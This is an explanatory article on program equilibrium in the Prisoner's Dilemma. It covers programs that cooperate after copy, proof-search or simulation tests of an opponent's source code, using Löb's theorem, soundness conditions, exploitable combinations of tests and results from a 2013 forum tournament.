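# Programs that cooperate when any of several source-code tests passes

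## Games between programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then picks the player's move. Reading the opponent's code allows outcomes that a one-shot game normally rules out, above all cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Usually, the program tests the opponent's source code for some property and cooperates if the test passes. Researchers have proposed several quite different tests, and a single program can run more than one of them and cooperate as soon as any passes. The outcome then depends a good deal on how each test works.

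Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that program games could model interactions between AI agents, smart contracts, or institutions with transparent rules. The theory itself requires only a game and a set of programs.

### The game and its equilibria

The base game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

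| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who choose their moves directly therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each.

In the program game, each player chooses a program and receives the payoff it earns by playing the other player's program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The definition needs a convention for programs that run forever. Oesterheld treats not halting as a default move, such as defection. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined and compare only programs that halt against each other with probability 1.

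The oldest way to reach 3 each is to recognise a copy. The program is called "Cooperate with Copies" (CwC), or CliqueBot:

```
CwC(opponent):
    if opponent's text == CwC's text: cooperate
    else: defect
```

If both players submit CwC, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, CwC defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Oesterheld credits the idea to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), and after them to Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). Tennenholtz also named the field and proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by independent strategies, as long as no player gets less than the others could force on them.

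CwC has to compare the opponent's source with its own, but it can't simply contain its full text, because it would then have to be longer than itself. It can instead be written as a quine, a program that rebuilds its own source. It stores a template of itself with one gap and, when run, fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the complete program text. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), Howard wrote a working example in BASIC that prints "Same Program" when its input is identical to itself and "Different Program" otherwise. In logic, the diagonal lemma does the same for formulas, producing a sentence that refers to itself. Most papers skip the construction and give each program its own source as an extra input, which does not affect the results.

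### Programs that look past the text

Four later programs do not require an exact copy. Three of them search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so it can prove statements about what a program does and what PA itself can prove. DefectBot, which appears in the third program, always defects.

```
DUPOC(opponent):
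    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with DUPOC": cooperate
    else: defect

CIMCIC(opponent):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC cooperates with opponent,
                  then opponent cooperates with CIMCIC": cooperate
    else: defect

PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot": cooperate
    else: defect

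εGFB(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent against εGFB and copy its move
```

DUPOC stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published it as FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and credited the main result about it to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Andrew Critch, who later worked out the version with limited proof length, named it DUPOC.

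PrudentBot comes from the same 2014 paper. Its second condition makes it defect against programs that cooperate with everybody. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that a program like DUPOC defects against DefectBot, which DUPOC does because its search finds no proof. PA cannot prove that any search will find no proof, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything.

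*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) introduced CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"). CIMCIC tries to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is weaker than the statement DUPOC tries to prove, which is that the opponent will cooperate.

εGFB, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, proves nothing. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed it and compared it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. When two εGFBs meet, each usually simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on down. At every level there is a chance ε that the program stops and cooperates. Sooner or later one does, the level above copies it, and cooperation travels back up to the top. The chain is 1/ε runs long on average, so about a hundred runs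 for ε = 0.01.

### Why two proof searchers cooperate

It is much less obvious that two DUPOCs cooperate. Each one searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and defects if it finds none, so each seems to depend on the other going first. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do. After a few minutes for discussion, about 95% predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect. In fact both searches succeed and the programs cooperate, because of a theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955.

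Write □P for the statement "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

> If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a proof of P in PA would imply P, then PA can prove P. PA therefore proves this implication only for statements it can already prove, though one might expect it to do so for every statement.

The proof uses self-reference once more. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P", in symbols Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). From there:

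1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then its equivalent, □Ψ → P, is provable as well.
2. If Ψ is provable, PA can also prove that it is provable, by checking the proof. Together with step 1, this makes P provable.
3. By the theorem's premise, P is then true. So PA has shown that □Ψ implies P.
4. But "□Ψ implies P" is just what Ψ amounts to. PA has therefore proved Ψ, hence □Ψ holds, and hence P.

Take two DUPOCs, possibly by different programmers. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B is true. In the same way, the first program's code makes □B → A true. Both facts can be proved in PA from the source code. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so PA also proves that □(A and B) implies (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A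 and B", so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give this version of the argument because it doesn't assume that the two programs are identical. They add that it works across programming languages, and even for some pairs that search for proofs in different formal systems.

Critch and colleagues also define the mirror image of DUPOC, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though they sound friendlier than DUPOC. The argument is the same with the moves swapped, so the self-fulfilling statement is now "we both defect". The outcome depends on which move the program makes when it finds a proof, so the theorem does not favour cooperation as such.

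### What changes when the search has a limit

DUPOC in the form above is not really a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, and an unlimited search may never end. A real program needs a length limit k. It searches all proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them proves the statement. Löb's theorem as stated does not cover this case, because a proof may exist but be longer than k characters.

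*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016; journal version 2019) extends Löb's theorem to proofs of bounded length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙ mean "provable in at most n characters". Suppose the proof system can show, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) implies p(k), where f is a function that grows fast enough. If checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, f only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Take p(k) to be "DUPOC with budget k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) = k. The premise then follows directly from the code, so two DUPOCs with the same budget cooperate once k is large enough. This is plausible because a single argument of fixed length covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as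 it takes to write k down, which grows much more slowly than the budget.

Below the threshold, DUPOC can fail even in trivial cases. Critch notes that it defects against a program that always cooperates if k is too small for the proof that its opponent cooperates. "Large enough" is also still vague, and Critch and colleagues list as an open problem a tool that would report the budget each match needs. They assume a search through all strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They point out that the theorem doesn't depend on this order, and that a program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

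Barasz and colleagues wrote that an interested reader could construct bounded versions of all their agents, given the right parameters. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues were not sure of this, and they listed whether a bounded PrudentBot exists as an open problem. Bounded versions of DUPOC and CIMCIC are known to exist.

### Unexploitable is not the same as in equilibrium

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates against an opponent that defects. CwC is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates too. DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, so it is unexploitable as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements. CIMCIC is unexploitable under the same condition. It cooperates only after proving "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", so whenever it cooperates, the opponent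 does too.

Unexploitability is a property of a single program against every possible opponent, whereas a pair of programs is in program equilibrium when neither player could gain by switching to another program. Two unexploitable programs need not be in equilibrium. For example, DUPOC and DefectBot are both unexploitable, and they defect against each other and get 1 each, but the player who submitted DefectBot could have got 3 by submitting DUPOC.

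εGFB shows the opposite combination. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε, so it is not strictly unexploitable. All the same, two εGFBs form a program equilibrium provided ε is at most 2/3, because an occasional 4 does not make up for the loss of a steady 3.

If a program that does not randomise is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, then two copies of it are in equilibrium. Each copy gets 3, and the only higher payoff in the table is the 4 for defecting alone, which an unexploitable program never allows its opponent to get. The equilibrium may be weak, though. A player who replaces DUPOC with a program that always cooperates still gets 3 against DUPOC, so that player has no incentive to switch back.

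### Why one test may not be enough

CwC's test is quick and certain, but almost no opponent passes it. Critch gives the example of a copy with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. The two programs defect against each other, so each gets 1 instead of 3, although they behave alike in every other respect. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces are enough to cause this. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so CwC can't be fixed in general by comparing programs' behavior instead of their text. A list of approved texts would help a little, but Barasz and colleagues reject it as brittle because someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

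Proof search still works on rewritten programs, but it can miss true facts. The proof may be longer than k, or the fact may be true but have no proof in PA. Cooper and colleagues also say it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of some opponents, such as large neural networks.

Simulation works however opaque the opponent is, because it only requires running the opponent's code. But two programs that only simulate each other never finish. εGFB avoids this loop by cooperating some of the time without simulating its opponent, and the smaller ε is, the longer the chain of simulations becomes. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that names simulation and proof as the two standard approaches, lists these potentially long run times as a drawback.

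Proof search and simulation fail against different opponents. A neural network may be quick to run even if no proof search can establish what it will do. A DUPOC with a large budget that searches for proofs in alphabetical order is infeasible to simulate, but a fairly short proof shows what it will do. A player that relies on proofs and one that relies on simulation can still cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proves that εGFB cooperates with DUPOC, with CIMCIC and with a version of PrudentBot whose second condition is slightly changed. The podcast interview AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) also covers this compatibility. A single player could instead combine both approaches with the copy test in one program, M, which cooperates if the copy test, the proof test or the simulation test passes and otherwise defects.

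## When accepting on any test is safe

M runs three tests on its opponent and cooperates as soon as one of them passes:

```
M(opponent):
    if opponent's text == M's text: cooperate
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       "opponent cooperates with M": cooperate
    if running opponent against M returns "cooperate": cooperate
    else: defect
```

M's tests come from CwC, DUPOC and εGFB, but they refer to M where the original programs referred to themselves, and the simulation has no random part. M and its opponents are deterministic for now, because randomised opponents raise separate problems. No paper seems to study this combined program, so results about M have to be built from what others have proved about its parts.

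A test is sound if it passes only when the opponent cooperates with the program running it. A sound test may still fail for many cooperative opponents, and the copy test fails for almost all of them.

### Safety and equilibrium

If every test is sound and M halts, then M is unexploitable. M cooperates only after a test has passed, and a sound test passes only if the opponent cooperates with M. So whenever M cooperates, the opponent does too.

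This argument holds for any number of tests, however they work. If a programmer adds more tests, M remains unexploitable as long as all of them are sound for the enlarged program, but that condition is difficult to meet.

No opponent can earn more than 3 against an unexploitable program M. So if two unexploitable programs cooperate with each other, each player gets 3 and neither could get more by submitting a different program. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, whether or not the two programs have the same code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give this argument for two DUPOCs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, and it works for any payoffs that make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

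Two copies of M meet the criterion because the copy test makes them cooperate, whatever the proof budget and without Löb's theorem. M and CwC do not meet it, although both are unexploitable. CwC defects against M, all of M's tests fail, and each player gets 1, but M's player could have got 3 by submitting CwC.

### Proofs, simulations and halting

M's proof test is sound if everything the proof system proves is true. Duclaux and colleagues show that this condition holds for a fully specified system consisting of PA, two symbols for the moves, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1. The whole numbers satisfy these axioms, so they also satisfy whatever follows from them. They conclude that DUPOC and CIMCIC are unexploitable, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument.

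This safety result holds for every proof budget k. With a small k, M misses more proofs and defects more often, but it still cannot be exploited.

For opponents that halt, the proof system only needs to contain PA and be consistent. If an opponent halts and defects against M, a proof in PA can follow the run step by step to show that it defects. A consistent system that contains PA therefore cannot prove that the opponent cooperates.

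Opponents that never halt are different, if running forever counts as defecting. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in PA and cooperate once it finds one. Assuming that PA is consistent, the search never ends. Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a system that is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but proves that the searching program will eventually cooperate. A DUPOC that used this system would therefore cooperate and get 0. Barasz and colleagues point out that such a DUPOC still cooperates with one that uses PA+1, so the flaw might not show in ordinary matches.

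The proof test must also accept only formal proofs, because plausible arguments about these programs can be wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is also provable, because its first half is false. DIMCID then finds that proof and defects. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does.

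The simulation test is sound if the simulated run matches the real one. A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input, so the two runs match if the opponent is given M's exact text in the simulation and has no other way of telling the runs apart.

Both conditions came up in a tournament on the forum LessWrong, with 21 entries written in a dialect of Lisp. In the comments on Alex Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), participants worked out that entry T, which simulated its opponents, had cooperated with entry K even though K had defected against everyone. T's author guessed that K checked whether its opponent could print its own text exactly. Programs that print themselves often produce a reworded version first and exact copies only afterward, so K might cooperate with the copy in a simulation but defect against the original in the game. K's author confirmed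 that K made this check, but nobody established that it explained the result of this match. Another participant had included a condition meant to detect simulators that strip out an opponent's pauses, and called it a long shot.

The remaining premise is that M halts. If running forever counts as defection, as in Oesterheld's version of the game, M is safe even when it loops, because it still never cooperates with a defector, although it may get a payoff of 1 where 3 was possible. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined when a program runs forever, and they restrict some of the programs they consider so that none of those can use running forever as a strategy.

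The tournament had a harsher rule. According to one commenter, a program that ran out of time against a defector got 0, and the defector got 1. Looping therefore scored the same as being the only cooperator. One entry exploited this by waiting nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time. Its author expected to get only 1 point from such opponents anyway and wanted to lower their score by a point. Under such a rule, unexploitability alone does not protect M. It also matters whether M can get stuck in its own simulation, which depends on the order of its tests.

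### The tests have to be about M

Every test must concern what the opponent does against M. This is easy to get wrong, because the obvious way to combine several published programs is to run them unchanged:

```
Patchwork(opponent):
    if CwC(opponent) returns "cooperate": cooperate
    if DUPOC(opponent) returns "cooperate": cooperate
    else: defect
```

Both of the lines that lead Patchwork to cooperate are exploitable, although it consists of two unexploitable programs and defects against DefectBot. With a large enough budget, Patchwork and DUPOC cooperate with each other. Patchwork also cooperates with its own copy, because PA can prove that Patchwork cooperates with DUPOC, which is the proof that the DUPOC line looks for.

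To exploit the DUPOC line, a player can submit a program that cooperates only with DUPOC's exact text:

```
OnlyDUPOC(opponent):
    if opponent's text == DUPOC's text: cooperate
    else: defect
```

Against OnlyDUPOC, Patchwork runs DUPOC, which searches for a proof that OnlyDUPOC cooperates with DUPOC. The search succeeds, since the proof takes little more than comparing DUPOC's text with itself, and Patchwork cooperates. OnlyDUPOC, however, finds that Patchwork's text differs from DUPOC's and defects, so it gets 4 and Patchwork gets 0. The proof is correct, and DUPOC itself would have been safe against OnlyDUPOC, but the proof doesn't apply to Patchwork because Patchwork is a different program.

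Barasz and colleagues describe this weakness in a program they call JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC. Their analysis suggests that a designer could miss the problem by testing JustBot only against "modal agents", however many. These are programs whose moves depend only on what PA and its extensions can prove about the opponent's behaviour, and they include DUPOC and PrudentBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves exactly as DUPOC does and modal agents treat programs with the same behaviour alike. Only opponents that respond to the program's text itself can treat the two differently.

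The same mistake can prevent cooperation. The experiments by Duclaux and colleagues include DupocTrollBot, a program that defects against DUPOC's exact text and cooperates with every other program. A test of how it treats DUPOC would reject it. M's simulation test would correctly accept it because DupocTrollBot cooperates with M.

To avoid both errors, the programmer has to make every test refer to the complete text of M, including all the other tests. M can obtain this text as CwC does, by rebuilding its own source. Adding a test to M produces a new program, and the older tests must then refer to that new program as well. Even a tested and verified copy of DUPOC's code is therefore not safe to paste into M until the programmer changes its reference to itself into a reference to M.

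### Lists of accepted programs

CwC exploits the other line of Patchwork. When the two meet, Patchwork runs CwC on CwC's own text, the texts match, and Patchwork cooperates. CwC compares Patchwork's text with its own and defects because they differ. The same would happen if M's author replaced the copy test with a list of programs to accept that included both M's text and CwC's.

CwC does not belong on such a list, because it defects against every program except its copies and so would defect against M. It is unexploitable, forms an equilibrium with its copy, and has a long history in the literature, but none of this makes it cooperate with M. Barasz and colleagues, who consider lists brittle in any case, add that the programs on a list must be ones that would cooperate back with the program using the list.

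This makes it awkward even to stay compatible with an older version of the same program. Suppose version 1 accepts only its own copies, and version 2 accepts its own copies and version 1. Version 2's text differs from version 1's, so version 1 defects against it and gets 4. Changing version 1 to accept version 2 creates a third program, and the original version 1 still defects against version 2.

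DUPOC is a safer entry. If M's list contains DUPOC's text, there is a short proof that M cooperates with DUPOC, because M only has to find that text on its list. DUPOC cooperates if its budget is large enough to find this proof. Otherwise it defects, and M gets 0. An entry's safety can therefore depend on a single number in its code, so the programmer has to check each entry against the finished M and repeat the check after every change to M.

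### How EBot loses to TitForTatBot

Duclaux and colleagues transcribed several programs from the 2013 tournament, including one they call EBot, whose tests all concern third programs. It appears from its name to be entry E, by Devin Bayer. EBot uses three simple programs as probes: DefectBot, CooperateBot (which always cooperates) and MirrorBot (which simulates its opponent against MirrorBot and copies the opponent's move).

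```
EBot(opponent):
    if opponent cooperates with DefectBot: defect
    else if opponent cooperates with CooperateBot: cooperate
    else if opponent cooperates with MirrorBot: cooperate
    else: defect

TitForTatBot(opponent):
    if opponent cooperates with CooperateBot: cooperate
    else: defect
```

EBot exploits opponents that cooperate with DefectBot, since they are easy to exploit. Among the rest, it cooperates with those that treat a cooperative program well. TitForTatBot follows the same rule as the sample entry in the tournament's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*. Despite its name, it has no earlier rounds to respond to.

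When the two programs meet, EBot reaches its decision as follows:

1. EBot runs TitForTatBot against DefectBot. Inside this simulation, TitForTatBot runs DefectBot against CooperateBot and gets a defection, so TitForTatBot defects. EBot moves on to its next test.
2. EBot runs TitForTatBot against CooperateBot. TitForTatBot now runs CooperateBot against CooperateBot and gets cooperation, so it cooperates. EBot's test passes and EBot cooperates.

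TitForTatBot has only one test to run:

1. TitForTatBot runs EBot against CooperateBot.
2. Inside this simulation, EBot runs CooperateBot against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates, as always, and EBot therefore defects.
3. TitForTatBot has received a defection, so it defects against EBot.

With the payoffs used here, EBot gets 0 and TitForTatBot gets 4. EBot's simulations were exact, and it correctly found that TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. But EBot never simulated TitForTatBot against EBot, which is the match that determines these payoffs.

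EBot cooperates with its own copy. It defects against both DefectBot and CooperateBot but cooperates with MirrorBot, so its MirrorBot test passes. Two EBots therefore get 3 each, but they are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to TitForTatBot and get 4.

Even DUPOC may exploit EBot. With a large enough budget, DUPOC defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with it. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove that EBot will cooperate. This requires proving that its own search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates would fail, and this proof has to fit into the same budget as the search. Duclaux and colleagues link the question of whether it fits to an open problem about proof length. If the proof doesn't fit, DUPOC defects and gets 4.

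M does better against TitForTatBot. M cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with M. M's simulation test detects this if its proof test hasn't already, so M cooperates too and both players get 3.

More probes would not make EBot safe. For any finite list of probes that does not include EBot, someone can write a program that gives the desired response to each probe and defects against everything else. Duclaux and colleagues point out that, in black-box testing generally, a player whose program is tested only on certain inputs can change its behavior on all other inputs undetected. Testing deters such changes only if the program cannot distinguish the test inputs from the real one. In a program game, the real input is the other player's source code, so the program can distinguish it from a probe with a single comparison.

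Testing how the opponent treats a third program is still useful as an extra condition for cooperating. PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, but it also requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and that requirement alone keeps it unexploitable. The DefectBot check can only turn cooperation into defection. Barasz and colleagues give a good reason to include it by proving that a modal agent that looks only at how the opponent treats the agent itself cannot both cooperate with DUPOC and defect against CooperateBot. EBot's check on DefectBot is harmless for the same reason as PrudentBot's, but EBot is exploitable because passing either of its other two tests is enough for it to cooperate.

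A test also has to be about the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues study a variant of the game in which a program can't see the opponent's code and receives only probabilities for which program it might be facing. Their version of DUPOC for this setting adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove will cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the program assigns 90% to candidates it can prove will cooperate, it cooperates even when the actual opponent is DefectBot. The proofs are correct about how those candidates would act toward this program, but the actual opponent isn't one of them.

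### When tests make mistakes

In practice, a test may be slightly unsound. The proof checker may have a bug, for example, or the opponent may be able to recognise a simulation. When one passed test is enough, these errors add up. Suppose a defector has a 1% chance of wrongly passing the copy test, a 2% chance for the proof test and a 3% chance for the simulation test, and that the errors are independent. M rejects the defector only if all three tests do, so the probability of wrongly accepting it is

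> 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.059,

or about 5.9%. This is almost twice the error rate of the worst test. The exact figure depends on independence. If the defectors that pass the copy test and the proof test also pass the simulation test, the total is only 3%, and if no defector passes more than one test, it is 6%. In no case is it lower than the rate of the worst test. The total also grows with the number of tests: twenty independent tests with an error rate of 1% each would wrongly accept a defector about 18% of the time.

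The equilibrium can hold despite error rates like these. If M wrongly accepts a defector with probability q, the defector gets 4 with probability q and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3q. For q = 0.059 this is about 1.18, far below the 3 that a player gets by cooperating with M. Defecting is better only if q is greater than 2/3, the same limit as for ε in εGFB.

The other player chooses a program deliberately and may well know which tests M is likely to run, so this calculation should not treat M's opponent as a random defector. M is deterministic, so a particular program either passes its tests or doesn't, and the 1% can only be the share of some population of defectors that would pass. The other player needs only one defector that passes one test to get 4 every time. If such defectors are easy to find, a test that is wrong about 1% of defectors can be as bad as one that is wrong about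 half of them.

Entry U in the 2013 tournament was an extreme case. A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* who traced the programs' decisions found that U cooperated with K because K's code contained the word "quine". U also cooperated with an unconditional defector because that program's code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" or "thread". Both tests accepted a program that defected, and any defector could have passed the first by including the word "quine" anywhere in its code.

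## Which opponents each test adds

Most of the known designs already cooperate with each other, so M improves on its parts mainly against less familiar opponents. Combining tests would be most useful if programs built on different tests defected against each other.

### Four designs that already cooperate

Oesterheld compares DUPOC, CIMCIC, εGFB and a relaxed PrudentBot. The original PrudentBot needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but εGFB cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The relaxed version, PB_θ, only needs a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The theorem is:

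If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of these four programs cooperate with each other, and every such pair is a program equilibrium.

This covers ten pairings, counting each program's match with its own copy. Barasz and colleagues had already proved that PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, and Critch and colleagues had proved that DUPOC cooperates with CIMCIC. Oesterheld added the pairings of PrudentBot with CIMCIC and of εGFB with each of the three proof-based programs. The pairs are equilibria because no program can get more than 3 on average against any of the four. Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length.

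The original PrudentBot corresponds to θ = 1, so it defects against εGFB however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, PrudentBot gets 1.03 on average and εGFB gets 0.99, although both could have had 3. With ε = 2/3, θ must be at most 1/3, which weakens the prudence requirement so much that PB_θ accepts opponents that cooperate with DefectBot two times out of three.

### The proof for DUPOC and εGFB

Let D be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with εGFB" and E the statement "εGFB cooperates with DUPOC". The proof has five steps:

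1. PA ⊢ □E → D. If there is a proof that εGFB cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. This follows from DUPOC's code.
2. PA ⊢ D → E. εGFB either cooperates without looking or copies DUPOC's move. If DUPOC cooperates, εGFB cooperates in both cases.
3. PA ⊢ □E → E. This combines the first two steps.
4. PA ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem.
5. DUPOC finds the proof of E and cooperates, and εGFB therefore cooperates too.

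Since εGFB is random, E has to mean that it cooperates whatever random bits it draws. Oesterheld treats the randomness as an extra input, an infinite string of random bits. For ε = 1/2ⁿ, εGFB cooperates at once if the first n bits are all 0, and otherwise it runs DUPOC. A proof in PA only has to cover these two cases, so it needs no probability theory.

When DUPOC plays against εGFB, only DUPOC searches for a proof, whereas two DUPOCs depend on each other's proof searches. εGFB copies DUPOC's action. Oesterheld attributes the two programs' compatibility to this copying, because it makes playing against εGFB like playing against a copy of oneself.

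### M against the same programs

M has both a proof test and a simulation test, so it can fill either role in this argument. Against DUPOC, it can fill the role of εGFB. Let A be the statement "M cooperates with DUPOC" and B the statement "DUPOC cooperates with M".

1. PA ⊢ □A → B, from DUPOC's code.
2. PA ⊢ B → A. If DUPOC cooperates with M, then either an earlier test passes or M's simulation returns "cooperate". M cooperates in both cases.
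3. PA ⊢ □A → A, from the first two steps.
4. PA ⊢ A, by Löb's theorem. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and so does M.

Step 2 does not depend on whether M's proof search succeeds, so M's budget can be tiny as long as DUPOC's is large enough. But the argument assumes that M can finish simulating DUPOC, which is unrealistic if DUPOC's budget is large. If M has to abandon the simulation, it can still use its proof test. M's code then gives □B → A instead of B → A, and the two programs cooperate for the same reason as two DUPOCs, provided that their budgets are equal and large enough.

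Against εGFB, M plays the role of DUPOC. Let A be "M cooperates with εGFB for every random draw" and B be "εGFB cooperates with M for every random draw". M runs its proof test before its simulation, so □B → A. εGFB copies M or cooperates anyway, so A → B. Together these give □B → B, so B follows by Löb's theorem. With a large enough budget, M finds the proof and cooperates without simulating anything.

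CIMCIC is easier because M's simulation test ensures that if CIMCIC cooperates with M, M cooperates too, and this has a short proof that does not need Löb's theorem. Oesterheld uses the same argument for CIMCIC and εGFB.

The idealised PrudentBot, with no limit on proof length, also cooperates with M. It must first establish that M defects against DefectBot. In that match, M's copy test fails and its simulation returns "defect". PA+1 proves that the proof test also fails, just as it does for DUPOC. PrudentBot's second condition therefore holds, and the rest of the argument is the same as for DUPOC.

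So M gets 3 against all four robust designs, but DUPOC alone would too (with the relaxed PrudentBot if εGFB is to be included). A player who expects only these opponents has no reason to combine tests.

### The copy test helps only against copies

CwC is the only older design outside this group. No disjunction makes it a partner for M, even one that includes a copy test, because each program's copy test looks only for that program's own text.

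The copy test therefore adds only one opponent, M itself, and is often unnecessary even then. Two versions of M that differ only in a comment fail each other's copy tests, but with a large enough budget each can prove that the other cooperates, just as two DUPOCs can. The copy test matters when the budget is too small for this proof, and it saves a long search when the budget is large enough.

Simulation-based programs treat two opponents that act alike in the same way, which Cooper and colleagues consider an advantage. The copy test can treat such opponents differently.

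### When one test makes another redundant

If every opponent that passes test S also passes test T, then a program that accepts on "S or T" accepts the same opponents as a program that uses T alone. S may still be worth keeping if it is faster.

For example, DUPOC's test requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with M, while CIMCIC's requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with M if M cooperates. A few more lines turn any proof of the first kind into one of the second. If M used both tests, DUPOC's could therefore add only opponents for which the shortest proof fits into the budget but becomes too long with the extra lines. Raising the budget for CIMCIC's test by that small amount removes even these cases.

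Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC's test accepts no opponents that DUPOC's test doesn't, even though its condition looks much easier to meet. Suppose PA proves "if M cooperates, the opponent cooperates". PA can also prove that this proof exists. Since M's code makes it cooperate whenever such a proof exists, PA proves that M cooperates. It therefore proves that the opponent cooperates, which is DUPOC's condition.

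When proof length is limited, CIMCIC's test has an advantage, because the second proof has to describe the first one and may be too long. The programmer should therefore use CIMCIC's test instead of DUPOC's, and there is little point in having both. The difference may be small in practice, since Duclaux and colleagues find that the two programs make the same move against all eight programs in their main library, under their usual assumption about some unresolved matches.

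The forum thread *Is there only one FairBot?* starts from the observation that definitions of FairBot from different sources keep turning out to be equivalent. The opening post asks whether this holds for every unexploitable program of a certain simple kind that cooperates with its own copy. A commenter gives a counterexample, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If Q means that the opponent cooperates, this program's condition is □□Q, while DUPOC's is □Q.

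If PA is sound, it proves that a proof of Q exists exactly when one does, because PA can verify any actual proof. The variant is also unexploitable, and another application of Löb's theorem shows that it cooperates with DUPOC.

PrudentBot nevertheless cooperates with DUPOC and defects against the variant. To cooperate with the variant, PrudentBot would have to prove in PA+1 that the variant defects against DefectBot. That requires proving that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, which amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+1 can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

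Suppose a programmer adds the □□Q test to the idealised M. The test is sound and passes only when the old proof test would pass, but PrudentBot can no longer prove that M defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against M, and M gets 1 instead of 3. A redundant test can lose M a partner because opponents respond to what they can prove about M as well as to what M does.

### M copies its opponent's move

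Simulation absorbs much more than one kind of proof test. Take a deterministic opponent that M can simulate in time.

- If the opponent cooperates with M, the simulation returns "cooperate". M cooperates, at the latest when it reaches this test.
- If the opponent defects against M, no sound test passes, and M defects.

M therefore plays the same move as its opponent, so both players get 3 or both get 1. M never gets 0, but it also never gets 4, even against a program that always cooperates. DefectBot and PrudentBot both get 4 against that program.

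The opponent's designer is left to choose between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 1. This helps sustain cooperation, but M's own player does worse as a result whenever the opponent would have cooperated anyway.

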